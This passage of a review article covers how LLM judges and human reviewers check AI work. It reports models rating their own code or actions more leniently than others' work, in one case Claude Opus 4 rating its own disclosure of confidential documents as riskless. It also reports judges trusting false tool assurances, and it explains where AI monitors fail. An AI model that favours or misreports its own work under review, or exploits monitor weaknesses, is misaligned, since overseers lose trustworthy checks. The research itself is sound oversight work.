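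The AUROC fell because GPT-5's ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones. If GPT-5 had added two points to every rating, the patches would have stayed in the same order and the AUROC would not have changed. A developer therefore can't fully fix the problem by requiring a higher score for approval.

Models also judged safety more leniently when work was presented as their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had disclosed them itself earlier. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

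Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce self-preference. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the harmfulness of code and found no consistent effect. Roytburg and colleagues also got mixed results when they asked judges to reason step by step about their own wrong answers, and the excess self-preference grew in some Qwen models.

The bias was much weaker when the judge had not written the action itself. Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's correct and incorrect patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared as its own earlier messages. Developers usually test a judge on a fixed collection of examples written by other models or people. Such a test could give a coding agent's self-review a score of 0.99 when its score on the agent's own code would be closer to 0.9. In tests on fixed essays, seven of ten models rated a text as more harmful when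 it appeared to be their own, so a developer might conclude that these models judge their own work strictly.

The bias sometimes appeared even with fixed examples. In 200 written computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted noticeably although none of the judges had produced the actions. All of these tasks were short, so the study does not show how large the bias is after an agent has worked for hours.

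### Telling the judge who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the judge who wrote the insecure patch. In a new conversation, they told the judge that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. The average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Placing the patch in an earlier turn changed the ratings much more.

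Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. The same models then scored the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the models wrote no new text, the judges could not recognise a writing style.

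When selections were unlabelled, seven of the ten judges gave their own higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. This excludes two judges that barely distinguished between selections and put at least 81% of their ratings for each quality on two adjacent scores. Including them raised the average to 0.18 points. A further analysis of all ten judges found no significant average preference but large differences between them, so some may favour their own selections while others rate their own lower.

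Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labelled each one, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label. The true author made almost no difference to the score. Six judges gave higher scores with the "own" label, and lower scores with the "other" label, than they gave without labels.

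The two results conflict less than they seem to. The shifts are similar in size, since 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range and half a point on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. Khullar and colleagues treat a shift of that size as small because the position of the text had a far larger effect. Chae and colleagues, with 4,800 labelled ratings, could detect small shifts reliably. The tasks also differ. Insecure code has a definite fault, while a selection of story ingredients leaves more room for a label to influence the score. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10 and lowered scores for feasibility.

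In Ansari and colleagues' study, naming the model behind each medical answer slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The labels were product names, which carry reputations, and a judge may not know which product it is, whereas it would know that an answer labelled "your own" was its own. Company labels likewise made no meaningful difference to the code reviews in *The Quiet Bundling*.

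### Familiarity, recognition and commitment

One explanation for self-preference is that a model's own writing is familiar to it. Researchers measure this familiarity with perplexity, which is low when the model can easily predict a text. Chae and colleagues cite work by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that judges favour text with low perplexity. This could explain why Ansari and colleagues' judges favoured their own answers without seeing any names, but it cannot explain why the verdict on an identical text changes with its label or its place in the conversation.

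Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing outputs that a judge found similarly predictable, as measured by perplexity. Among the quarter of programs that a judge found most predictable, open-weight judges still missed failures in their own code about 1.5 times as often as in unrelated models' code. On a benchmark of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, the ratio in the most predictable quarter was 0.94. Familiarity could therefore explain the slight self-preference on simple instructions, but apparently not all of the self-preference on code.

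Another possible explanation is that judges favour their own work because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. However, when Roytburg and colleagues reran the summary experiment with their baseline, GPT-4 chose inferior summaries less often when they were its own (49%) than when they were other models' (67%). Pombal and colleagues found better support for the explanation. Open-weight judges wrongly passed failed tests 1.9 times as often on programs they identified as their own as on unrelated models' programs, but only 0.7 times as often on their own programs that they failed to identify. But judges may be more likely to identify a program as their own if they already judge it to be correct, in which case the favourable verdict would lead to the recognition rather than result from it.

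People often defend choices they have made, and Khullar and colleagues suggest that models do something similar. Their main evidence is that a judge rates a patch higher when it appears in the judge's own earlier turn, even though the text and its author stay the same. Commitment to an earlier choice cannot be the whole explanation, because another model's patch in the same place usually had much less effect. The bias seems to depend both on the judge having written the patch and on the conversation presenting it as something the judge has already done. They leave the mechanism to future work.

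Finally, a judge may repeat a misunderstanding without favouring its own work. If GPT-5 misread a programming problem when writing the code, it may misread the problem again when checking the code. That would explain some of the failures it missed in its own programs, but not why a new conversation improves its judgement of the same patch. The causes probably differ between tests, but the practical result is often that a model's mistakes are more likely to get through when the same model checks them.

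### Choosing the conversation and the judge

When an agent has to check its own action, the simplest precaution is to put the action into a new conversation without saying who wrote it. Developers may be tempted to ask a follow-up question in the same conversation instead, which takes less compute because the model has already processed the text. Those who do should test the judge on actions it has just produced itself.

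Starting a new conversation does not remove self-preference. All eight of Ansari and colleagues' judges favoured their own answers, even though they saw no names and no earlier turns. Using another model from the same family is unlikely to be a safe alternative. On average, judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it does not show whether judges also favour the other model in their family.

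A judge from another model family avoids the most obvious conflict but may be only partly independent. Pombal and colleagues note that most models probably share some training data or have learned from one another's outputs. An unrelated judge must also be good enough at the task. GPT-5 missed 38% of the failures in its own code, but Llama 4 Maverick missed 58% of the failures in code written by models unrelated to it. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama as the judge of GPT-5's programs would remove the self-preference but probably approve more faulty code.

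## Trials of structured procedures for machine judges

Developers can also change the steps a judge follows without replacing the judge. To test such a procedure, researchers run the same judge on the same cases with and without the extra steps, then compare its verdicts with known answers or with people's verdicts. The choice of standard matters because a step that brings a judge closer to people's verdicts can make it worse at picking the right answer.

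### Swapping, scoring and reasoning

In *Judging the Judges*, the independent researcher Sadman Kabir Soumik compared nine procedures on five judges. The detailed results cover these five:

- Plain prompt: the judge reads a question and two answers and returns "A", "B" or "tie".
- Swap: the judge does this twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If both calls pick the same answer, the verdict stands. If they disagree, the result is a tie.
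- Rubric: the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5, then gives a verdict. The verdict does not have to follow from the scores.
- Reasoning: the judge writes a step-by-step analysis before its verdict.
- Combined: a single prompt asks for both scores and reasoning, and the judge answers it twice, with the answers swapped.

The table shows each judge's percentage agreement with people on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that people have compared. The last column gives the share of ties under the plain prompt and the combined procedure.

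| Judge | Plain | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 24 → 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 4 → 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 4 → 20 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 4 → 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 3 → 16 |

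The combined procedure raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both gains remain significant after correcting for the 20 combinations of judge and procedure tested, but Llama's gain does not. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed, although a true gain of less than 4 or 5 points could easily go undetected in a sample of 400 pairs. Flash ended with the highest kappa, 0.549, and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, compared with about 1.5 cents for Claude. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025.

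### How much of the gain comes from ties

People rated 97 of the 400 pairs as ties, and a judge's verdict counts as correct only if it matches theirs exactly. A judge that never declares a tie can therefore agree with people on at most 76% of pairs. With the plain prompt, every judge except Claude declared a tie on only 3% or 4% of pairs.

Swapping makes up part of this shortfall automatically. It either keeps the first call's verdict or returns a tie. Apart from chance differences between runs, it can therefore raise agreement with people only on pairs they also called ties, and it can lower agreement on pairs where they preferred one answer. Flash gained 4.7 points from swapping alone, so the tie rule probably accounts for more than half of its total gain.

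Turning Flash's verdicts into ties at random would have lowered agreement, because its verdicts matched people's on 64% of pairs and people declared ties on only 24%. Instead, the pairs on which a judge's verdicts conflict seem to be ones that people also find close.

Claude's gain must have a different source, because the combined procedure halved its ties. Reasoning alone cut ties from 24% to 4% and raised agreement by 7.3 points. The tie rule, the rubric or both may have contributed to the remaining 4 points of the gain. The published results do not include a test of the combined prompt without the swap, which would separate their effects.

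Soumik tested the procedures on 200 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. One answer in each pair is always better, so a tie is always wrong. Swapping lowered the accuracy of all five judges, by between 1.5 points (Flash) and 11.1 points (GPT-4o), and the combined procedure lowered Llama's by 13 points. Reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% and that of three other judges by 3 or 4 points, but left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged.

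An overseer could send ties to a human reviewer instead of accepting them as verdicts. Swapping would then be worthwhile if it caught enough wrong verdicts to justify the extra reviews, but accuracy figures that count every tie as an error cannot show whether it does.

### Biases that survive the combined procedure

Soumik also measured each judge's biases, using pairs on which an unbiased judge should declare a tie. In the style pairs, one answer was in plain prose and the other presented the same content in markdown, with headings, bullet points and bold type. In the length pairs, one answer was longer, mostly because of filler. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other answer, so it runs from −1 to 1.

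| Judge | Markdown, plain prompt | Length, plain prompt | Length, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.28 |

The combined procedure had little effect on the preference for markdown, which was the largest bias in most of the judges. Claude's bias score rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, although its agreement with people increased by 11.5 points. Reasoning alone worked better, lowering the score to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

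Some preference for markdown may be reasonable, since headings can make an answer easier to use. In a small check on 30 pairs, two people (one of them Soumik) chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every machine judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The two people agreed on only about half of the pairs.

The combined procedure also moved four of the five judges towards longer answers. Each score comes from only 50 pairs, so any one of these changes could be due to chance. But a rubric that rewards completeness and depth could plausibly lead judges to favour length. GPT-4o's score rose almost as much with reasoning alone, so the rubric is probably not the only cause.

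Position bias was measured on pairs of identical answers, which can hide it, so the low scores (at most 0.04) don't rule it out. On MT-Bench, swapping the order of the answers raised GPT-4o's share of ties from 4% to 21%, so its verdicts on different answers changed quite often, either because of the order or by chance.

### Yes-or-no criteria and self-preference

Soumik's rubric leaves much to the judge's discretion. With a stricter kind of rubric, the judge checks whether an answer meets a specific requirement, such as containing no commas. Pombal and colleagues found that on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, self-preference was much weaker when judges used these yes-or-no criteria than when they chose between two answers. Comparing two answers directly may make it easier for a judge to recognise its own. But the criteria were not clearly better than asking for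 a single overall score.

A judge with high overall accuracy can still show self-preference. In the same researchers' code tests, GPT-5 gave the correct verdict 97% of the time, the highest rate of the twelve judges, even though it missed many failures in its own code.

Because many safety criteria are less objective than a code test, Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, in which judges apply human-written criteria to medical conversations. Self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Self-preference affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than criteria about accuracy, and criteria that described faults more than those that described merits.

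HealthBench has no ground truth for these verdicts, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges. That makes some results hard to interpret. Llama 4 Maverick appeared stricter with its own answers than with others', but it was one of the five judges, which would hide part of any self-preference.

### Reasons written to fit the verdict

An LLM writes its response from beginning to end, so an explanation that comes after the verdict cannot have influenced the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether such explanations reflect the texts or irrelevant cues. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, mostly two paraphrases with the same content. The summaries were labelled, truly or falsely, as the work of an LLM or an older program. When false labels left the verdict unchanged, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations still leaned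 towards the label, compared with 10% or less for three of the other models.

Tapwal and colleagues compared three procedures. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, the prompt also told it to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The third, "Proof-Before-Preference", has more steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them, without giving a verdict.
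2. The program locks the notes so that the judge cannot change them.
3. The judge scores each summary from the notes alone.
4. The scores determine the verdict.

Padding one summary with redundant text moved 4 to 11% of verdicts towards that summary under the first procedure, 9 to 14% under the second and at most 2% under the third. A more confident tone had similar effects. Listing criteria therefore made these judges more susceptible, perhaps because "completeness" and "fluency" let them justify a preference they already had. Another possible cause is that the published prompt for the second procedure asks for the verdict before the explanation, so the criteria may have shaped the explanation more than the verdict.

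Locked notes may have helped partly by making judges reluctant to choose. With no labels or other cues, judges with locked notes declared a tie on 82 to 94% of the equal pairs, while judges using the first procedure declared almost no ties. A tie is correct when two summaries have the same content, so these tests cannot show whether a judge with locked notes would still notice a serious difference. The study reports no confidence intervals.

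### Votes and vetoes

Combining the verdicts of several judges can sometimes correct a bias that no single judge corrects. Pombal and colleagues had judges from five model families vote on the IFEval criteria. The majority vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and showed less self-preference, though some remained. After further analysis, they attributed most of the improvement to including good judges and less to mixing families.

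A majority vote is much less useful when most judges are too lenient. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judged one another's feedback. The judges accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Because most feedback was valid, a judge that approved nearly everything still looked accurate.

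The researchers' solution was a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges flag it. If the judges were independent and each flagged 25% of invalid feedback and 4% of valid feedback, a majority vote, which needs at least eight flags, would catch only 1% of the invalid feedback. A veto by any four would catch 48% and wrongly reject 0.2% of the valid feedback. Real judges share many of their errors, so these figures only illustrate why a veto helps.

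AICET used the verdicts to estimate how good each model's feedback was. The largest error in these estimates was 17.6% without a jury, 14.8% with a majority vote and 2.8% with the veto. The share of wrong verdicts under the veto could be higher than 2.8%, because opposite mistakes cancel out in the estimate. If ten invalid pieces of feedback were accepted and ten valid ones rejected, the total would still be correct.

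A statistical correction reduced the largest error further, to 1.2%. It uses human labels for the output of five models to estimate how often each judge wrongly accepts or rejects feedback, then adjusts the totals. The labels took about 200 hours of work. Like the Rogan-Gladen formula, this correction applies only to totals. The veto is more relevant to decisions on individual cases, but a developer would need labelled cases to choose its threshold.

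### Warning the judge or asking for a second look

Telling the judge about the bias takes far fewer resources. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this with Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. A warning describes the bias before the judge reads the answers. In self-debiasing, the judge first gives a verdict without a warning. The same model then analyses whether the bias influenced that verdict, and the judge decides again after reading this analysis.

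Each judge evaluated about 500 cases for each of seven biases. Self-debiasing improved results in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 15 points. The warning improved results in 13 and worsened them in 7, nearly always by a point or less.

The warning worked better than self-debiasing against invented academic citations. It raised Claude's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6%, while self-debiasing raised it to 84.4%. Of the 106 cases that Claude had originally got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-debiasing 28. When asked to check its verdict for bias, Claude often identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still reported no bias because the answer was relevant to the question.

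These tests cannot detect overcorrection, because the invented citations, confident phrasing and polished formatting always appeared in the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored perfectly on the citation test. A fair test of a warning would also put these features in correct answers, as Lukassen and colleagues did with citations.

The developer also has to know which bias to name. When Claude was asked only about "any systematic bias" in the second look, accuracy rose by 0.8 points instead of 4.6 in the length test, and by 2 points instead of 5.6 in the citation test. The general question lost most of the gain on these two biases, although Yin and colleagues consider it nearly as effective because the final accuracies are similar. Giving Claude a list of all seven biases preserved more of the gain.

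### A separate critic

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, instead trained a separate model to detect bias. The detector reads the case and the judge's verdict, writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased. If the detector finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. The cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or a set limit is reached. The researchers trained the detector on a larger model's analyses, keeping only those that correctly identified whether a verdict was biased.

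A detector based on an 8-billion-parameter model raised the average accuracy of eight judges by 37 points in the length test, 10 points when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the wrong answer, and 8.5 points when the wrong answer had a more cheerful tone. Their consistency rose by 7 points in the position test.

The gain in the length test is probably not all due to removing bias. The researchers shortened the correct answer to a maths problem to a bare number but left the wrong answer with its full working. With the detector, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on these pairs rose from 20% to 92%. But it judged both the shortened pair and the original pair correctly in only 44% of cases, so it was right on at most 52% of the originals. It is odd that the judge did so much better when the correct answer had no working. The detector may have solved the problems itself or learned that the bare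 number was correct in these tests. The same detector also helped on factual questions, which were new to it, raising Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy in the length test from 71% to 80%.

Yin and colleagues tested this detector on their newer judges. On three biases it had not been trained on, it lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations of judge and bias. It also made all three judges less consistent when the answers swapped places, even though it had been trained on position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 84% to 60%. A detector trained on older judges' mistakes therefore needs retesting whenever the judge changes.

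### Deferring to a tool

Judges often receive other programs' findings along with the material under review. For example, an LLM that checks code for security flaws may receive notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied what happens when these notes are wrong. They used pairs of functions from real software, one with a known vulnerability and one with the fix. For vulnerable functions, they invented assurances that a missing safety check was present, and for fixed functions, alarms that an existing check was missing. For comparison, the models also reviewed the functions with true notes about the same operations.

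False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat detected from 75% to 64%. False alarms had the opposite effect from what one might expect. They raised its accuracy on fixed functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models and compared the two kinds of error:

asymmetry = rise in "safe" verdicts after false assurances − rise in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms

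The asymmetry averaged 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 24). False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 points, while false alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of them.

Models seem to miss false assurances mainly because they do not check them, rather than because they cannot. This failure to check resembles automation bias in people. In its reviews, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When separately prompted to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

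Liu and Gao tried eight remedies. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first set of functions. In a second set, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. They had picked this wording as the best of four on the first set, which probably exaggerated its benefit. They therefore developed the remaining remedies on one set of functions and tested the best of them on another.

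One remedy, similar to asking people to decide before they see advice, had the model review the code without the notes, give a verdict, and then reconsider with the notes. In the development set, this raised detection by only 5 points when the notes gave false assurances. It also made true notes more useful, raising accuracy by 5 points, but the researchers did not repeat that test on new functions.

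The best remedy was to check every claim in a separate call and then show the reviewing model which claims the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% (95% interval for the gain, 5 to 19 points) and left its accuracy with true notes unchanged. Another model, qwen-plus, gained 6 points, which could be due to chance. In the development set, removing the contradicted claims without mentioning them raised detection by 6 points, compared with 13 points for showing the model which claims were contradicted.

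On the first set of functions, the checking step rejected 45% of the true warnings but only 2% of the true assurances. Developers should therefore not let it delete warnings automatically.

### Choosing a procedure

The table lists the main benefit, cost and side effect of each step in these trials. The costs are relative to a single verdict from one judge.

| Step | What it improved | Extra cost | Side effect or risk |
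|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the order | Verdicts that depend on order | One call | Ties on clear cases |
| Yes-or-no criteria | Self-preference, compared with choosing between answers | Writing the criteria | Some self-preference remains |
| Reason first | Preference for markdown | Longer output | More preference for length in some judges |
| Lock the evidence | Influence of padding and confident tone | Several steps in sequence | More ties |
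| Minority veto | Leniency | Several judges | Depends on a well-chosen threshold |
| Warn the judge | Trust in invented citations | A few words | Possible overcorrection |
| Self-debiasing | Most of seven tested biases | Two calls | Possible overcorrection |
| Trained detector | Biases it was trained on, in older judges | About 7 seconds and a quarter of a cent per case | Less consistency in newer judges |
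| Check a tool's claims | Trust in false assurances | One call | Rejects many true warnings |

Reasoning before the verdict is a sensible default for judges that do not already do it, because it takes little extra computation and improved or preserved accuracy for all five judges on LLMBar. The other steps make most sense when a developer has found the corresponding bias in the judge. Adding them all would take a lot of computation, and their benefits may not accumulate. When Liu and Gao combined an early verdict with separate checking, detection under false assurances rose by 6 points, less than half the gain from checking alone.

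## Experiments on people who check AI advice

Having a model review code before it read a tool's notes helped only a little in Liu and Gao's trials. The idea of deciding first comes from research on people. In the standard experiment, a participant judges a case alone, sees advice from an AI system that is sometimes wrong, and then judges the case again. The first answer shows what the person would have said without the advice. If a reviewer correctly calls a command dangerous but changes the verdict after reading the advice "safe", the advice probably caused the mistake. A reviewer who called the command safe from the start would have made the mistake anyway.

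### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A remedy for one can easily make the other worse. Suppose people review 100 commands with the help of an LLM judge that is right about 80 of them, and a developer then adds a notice that the judge makes mistakes.

| | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
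| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Right advice rejected (of 80) | 8 | 14 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 80 | 80 |

The notice halves over-reliance, from 60% to 30%, but raises under-reliance from 10% to 17.5%. The reviewers' overall accuracy does not change, so measuring only over-reliance would make the notice look successful. With or without the notice, reviewers are exactly as accurate as they would be if they always followed the judge.

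For yes-or-no verdicts, the general relationship is:

accuracy = a × (1 − under-reliance) + (1 − a) × (1 − over-reliance)

Here, *a* is the share of advice that is right. If the notice changed people's behaviour by the same amounts, it would raise accuracy by 11 percentage points with a judge that was right half the time, but lower it by nearly 6 points with a judge that was right 95% of the time. Researchers need enough wrong advice to study, so their experiments often contain far more of it than a deployed system would give. The extra wrong advice favours remedies that simply make people more suspicious.

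Beck and colleagues' experiment with 2,784 participants, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, shows the same trade-off in reverse. Each participant received ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted, although the researchers had written these suggestions themselves. Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work made them accept more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other half, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

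Whether the extra work is a bad idea therefore depends on how serious each mistake is. If a wrong figure could do serious harm, a small gain in accuracy would not make up for letting more wrong figures through. Beck and colleagues suggest giving the two jobs to different people, so that those who reject a figure do not create work for themselves.

### How far advice sways people

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke a rule about which emissions count. On one table, 79% of participants rejected a correct suggestion, but seeing that it was correct required specialist knowledge of how companies account for electricity. Many of these errors seem to come from a lack of knowledge rather than excessive trust in a machine. The experiment does not measure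 the size of automation bias, because nobody did the task without suggestions.

The participants who were most sceptical of AI were also the most accurate, perhaps partly because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. Someone who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%. With a more reliable system, the sceptics' habit of rejecting correct suggestions would have lowered their accuracy more.

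Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured automation bias and anchoring in 28 pathology professionals. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, with a prediction from an AI system. These estimates matter in practice because one common way of sequencing tumour DNA needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells.

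Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias only when an expert first put an image on the correct side of the 25% line, then switched to the wrong side after the AI put it there. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates (7%). The AI's advice corrected a mistake in another 29, so by this count it did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 points, so most estimates improved or changed little, while some crossed the line in the wrong direction.

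The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among cases where a correct expert received wrong advice must be higher. But some of the 38 experts' verdicts might have changed without any advice, because people do not always give the same answer when they estimate the same image twice. A group that made both estimates without advice would have provided a baseline, as reruns do in tests of LLM judges.

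Anchoring is a matter of degree, and researchers often measure it with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a reviewer scores a transcript 7, sees an AI's score of 3 and settles on 4, the weight on the AI's advice is (4 − 7)/(3 − 7) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

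An expert can show one of the two biases without the other. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 20%, an expert's first estimate is 22% and the AI's is 40%. An expert who weights both estimates equally will answer 31%, which crosses the threshold and counts as automation bias. One who moves only to 24% has also shifted towards a wrong number, but this isn't automation bias because the sample is still on the correct side of the threshold.

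In a regression over all 560 cases, Rosbach and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.55 for the experts' own first estimates and 0.44 for the AI's predictions. An even split would be sensible if the expert and the AI were equally accurate and made independent errors, so these weights alone don't show bias. Better evidence of bias is that poor AI predictions still influenced the experts' estimates, though less strongly. The 0.44 weight probably overstates the AI's influence, because an expert who looked again and ignored the AI would correct some earlier errors, and those corrections would tend to bring the estimate closer to any reasonably accurate prediction.

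Half of the estimates had a ten-second limit. Under time pressure, people gave the AI's prediction more weight (0.48, up from 0.41), while the rate of automation bias stayed at 7%. The mistakes were also 8 points larger on average, but with only 19 cases in each condition, the margin of error is about ±12 points.

### When mistakes are rare

People searching for targets, such as weapons in X-rayed luggage, miss a larger share of them when they are rare than when they are common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Fatigue may contribute, but rarity can increase misses even when people stay attentive.

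Suppose each item gives a reviewer an impression of danger. It averages 0 for harmless items and 2 for dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The reviewer flags anything above a cut-off. The cut-off that produces the most correct verdicts depends on how common danger is:

cut-off = 1 + ½ × ln(share harmless / share dangerous)

| Share of items that are dangerous | Best cut-off | Dangerous items missed | Harmless items flagged |
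|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 83% | 0.2% |

The reviewers in the first and last rows are equally good at telling dangerous items from harmless ones. When dangerous items are rare, most items that look alarming are harmless, so a reviewer who tries to be right as often as possible will let most alarming items through.

The formula gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. If a miss had 49 times the weight of a false alarm, the best cut-off when 2% of items are dangerous would go back to 1.0. Out of 10,000 items, the reviewer would then catch 168 of the 200 dangerous ones instead of 34, but would also flag about 1,560 harmless ones instead of 16. Planting test cases among the real ones is another way to counter the effect, because it makes targets less rare.

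Anthropic's testers may have refused so few dangerous commands partly because such commands were rare, but that study had no comparison group that met them often. Mistakes are usually common in experiments on advice. More than half of the scored suggestions in Beck and colleagues' study were wrong, so participants may have caught a larger share of mistakes than they would have with a system that was rarely wrong.

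### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing began in medicine and aviation, with devices such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which a doctor pauses to reconsider. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which later researchers cite as the main evidence for it. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), the study's designs withheld information or made people commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they reduced over-reliance more reliably than explanations did. But participants often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome, according to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026).

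*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that cognitive forcing is most helpful to people with a high "need for cognition", a personality trait that describes how willing someone is to think hard when they don't have to. If so, it is least helpful to the people who are least inclined to think an answer through unprompted.

Later tests have been less encouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

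The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In the experiment, its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy after seeing the advice fell from 81% to 58%. Physicians who decided before seeing the advice did no better overall. On the last ten recordings, where every recommendation was wrong, they accepted 48% of them, while those who saw the advice first accepted 35%. The margin of error on that difference is about ±14 points, so deciding first may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

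Deciding before seeing the AI's advice helps only if people are willing to keep their answer when the AI disagrees. The unaided accuracy of the physicians who decided first did not decline significantly over the experiment, but from the second block onwards the advice made their final answers less accurate than their first ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that repeated disagreement with a supposedly excellent system made the physicians doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

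Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned the system's declining reliability without prompting, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked about changes in the system. The last ten recordings contained a further clue, because the sound and the picture on the screen came from different recordings. That mismatch may itself have confused people and contributed to the drop in the final block, along with the bad advice. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor such systems across many cases, since one doctor may see too few mistakes to recognise a pattern.

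Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 people decided how to respond to mental health emergencies based on the risk of violence. The AI's recommendations were biased, and three forcing designs failed to remove the influence of that bias, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to LLMs in decisions, notes that forcing may even increase automation bias in some settings and mentions the "alert fatigue" of physicians who face too many warnings.

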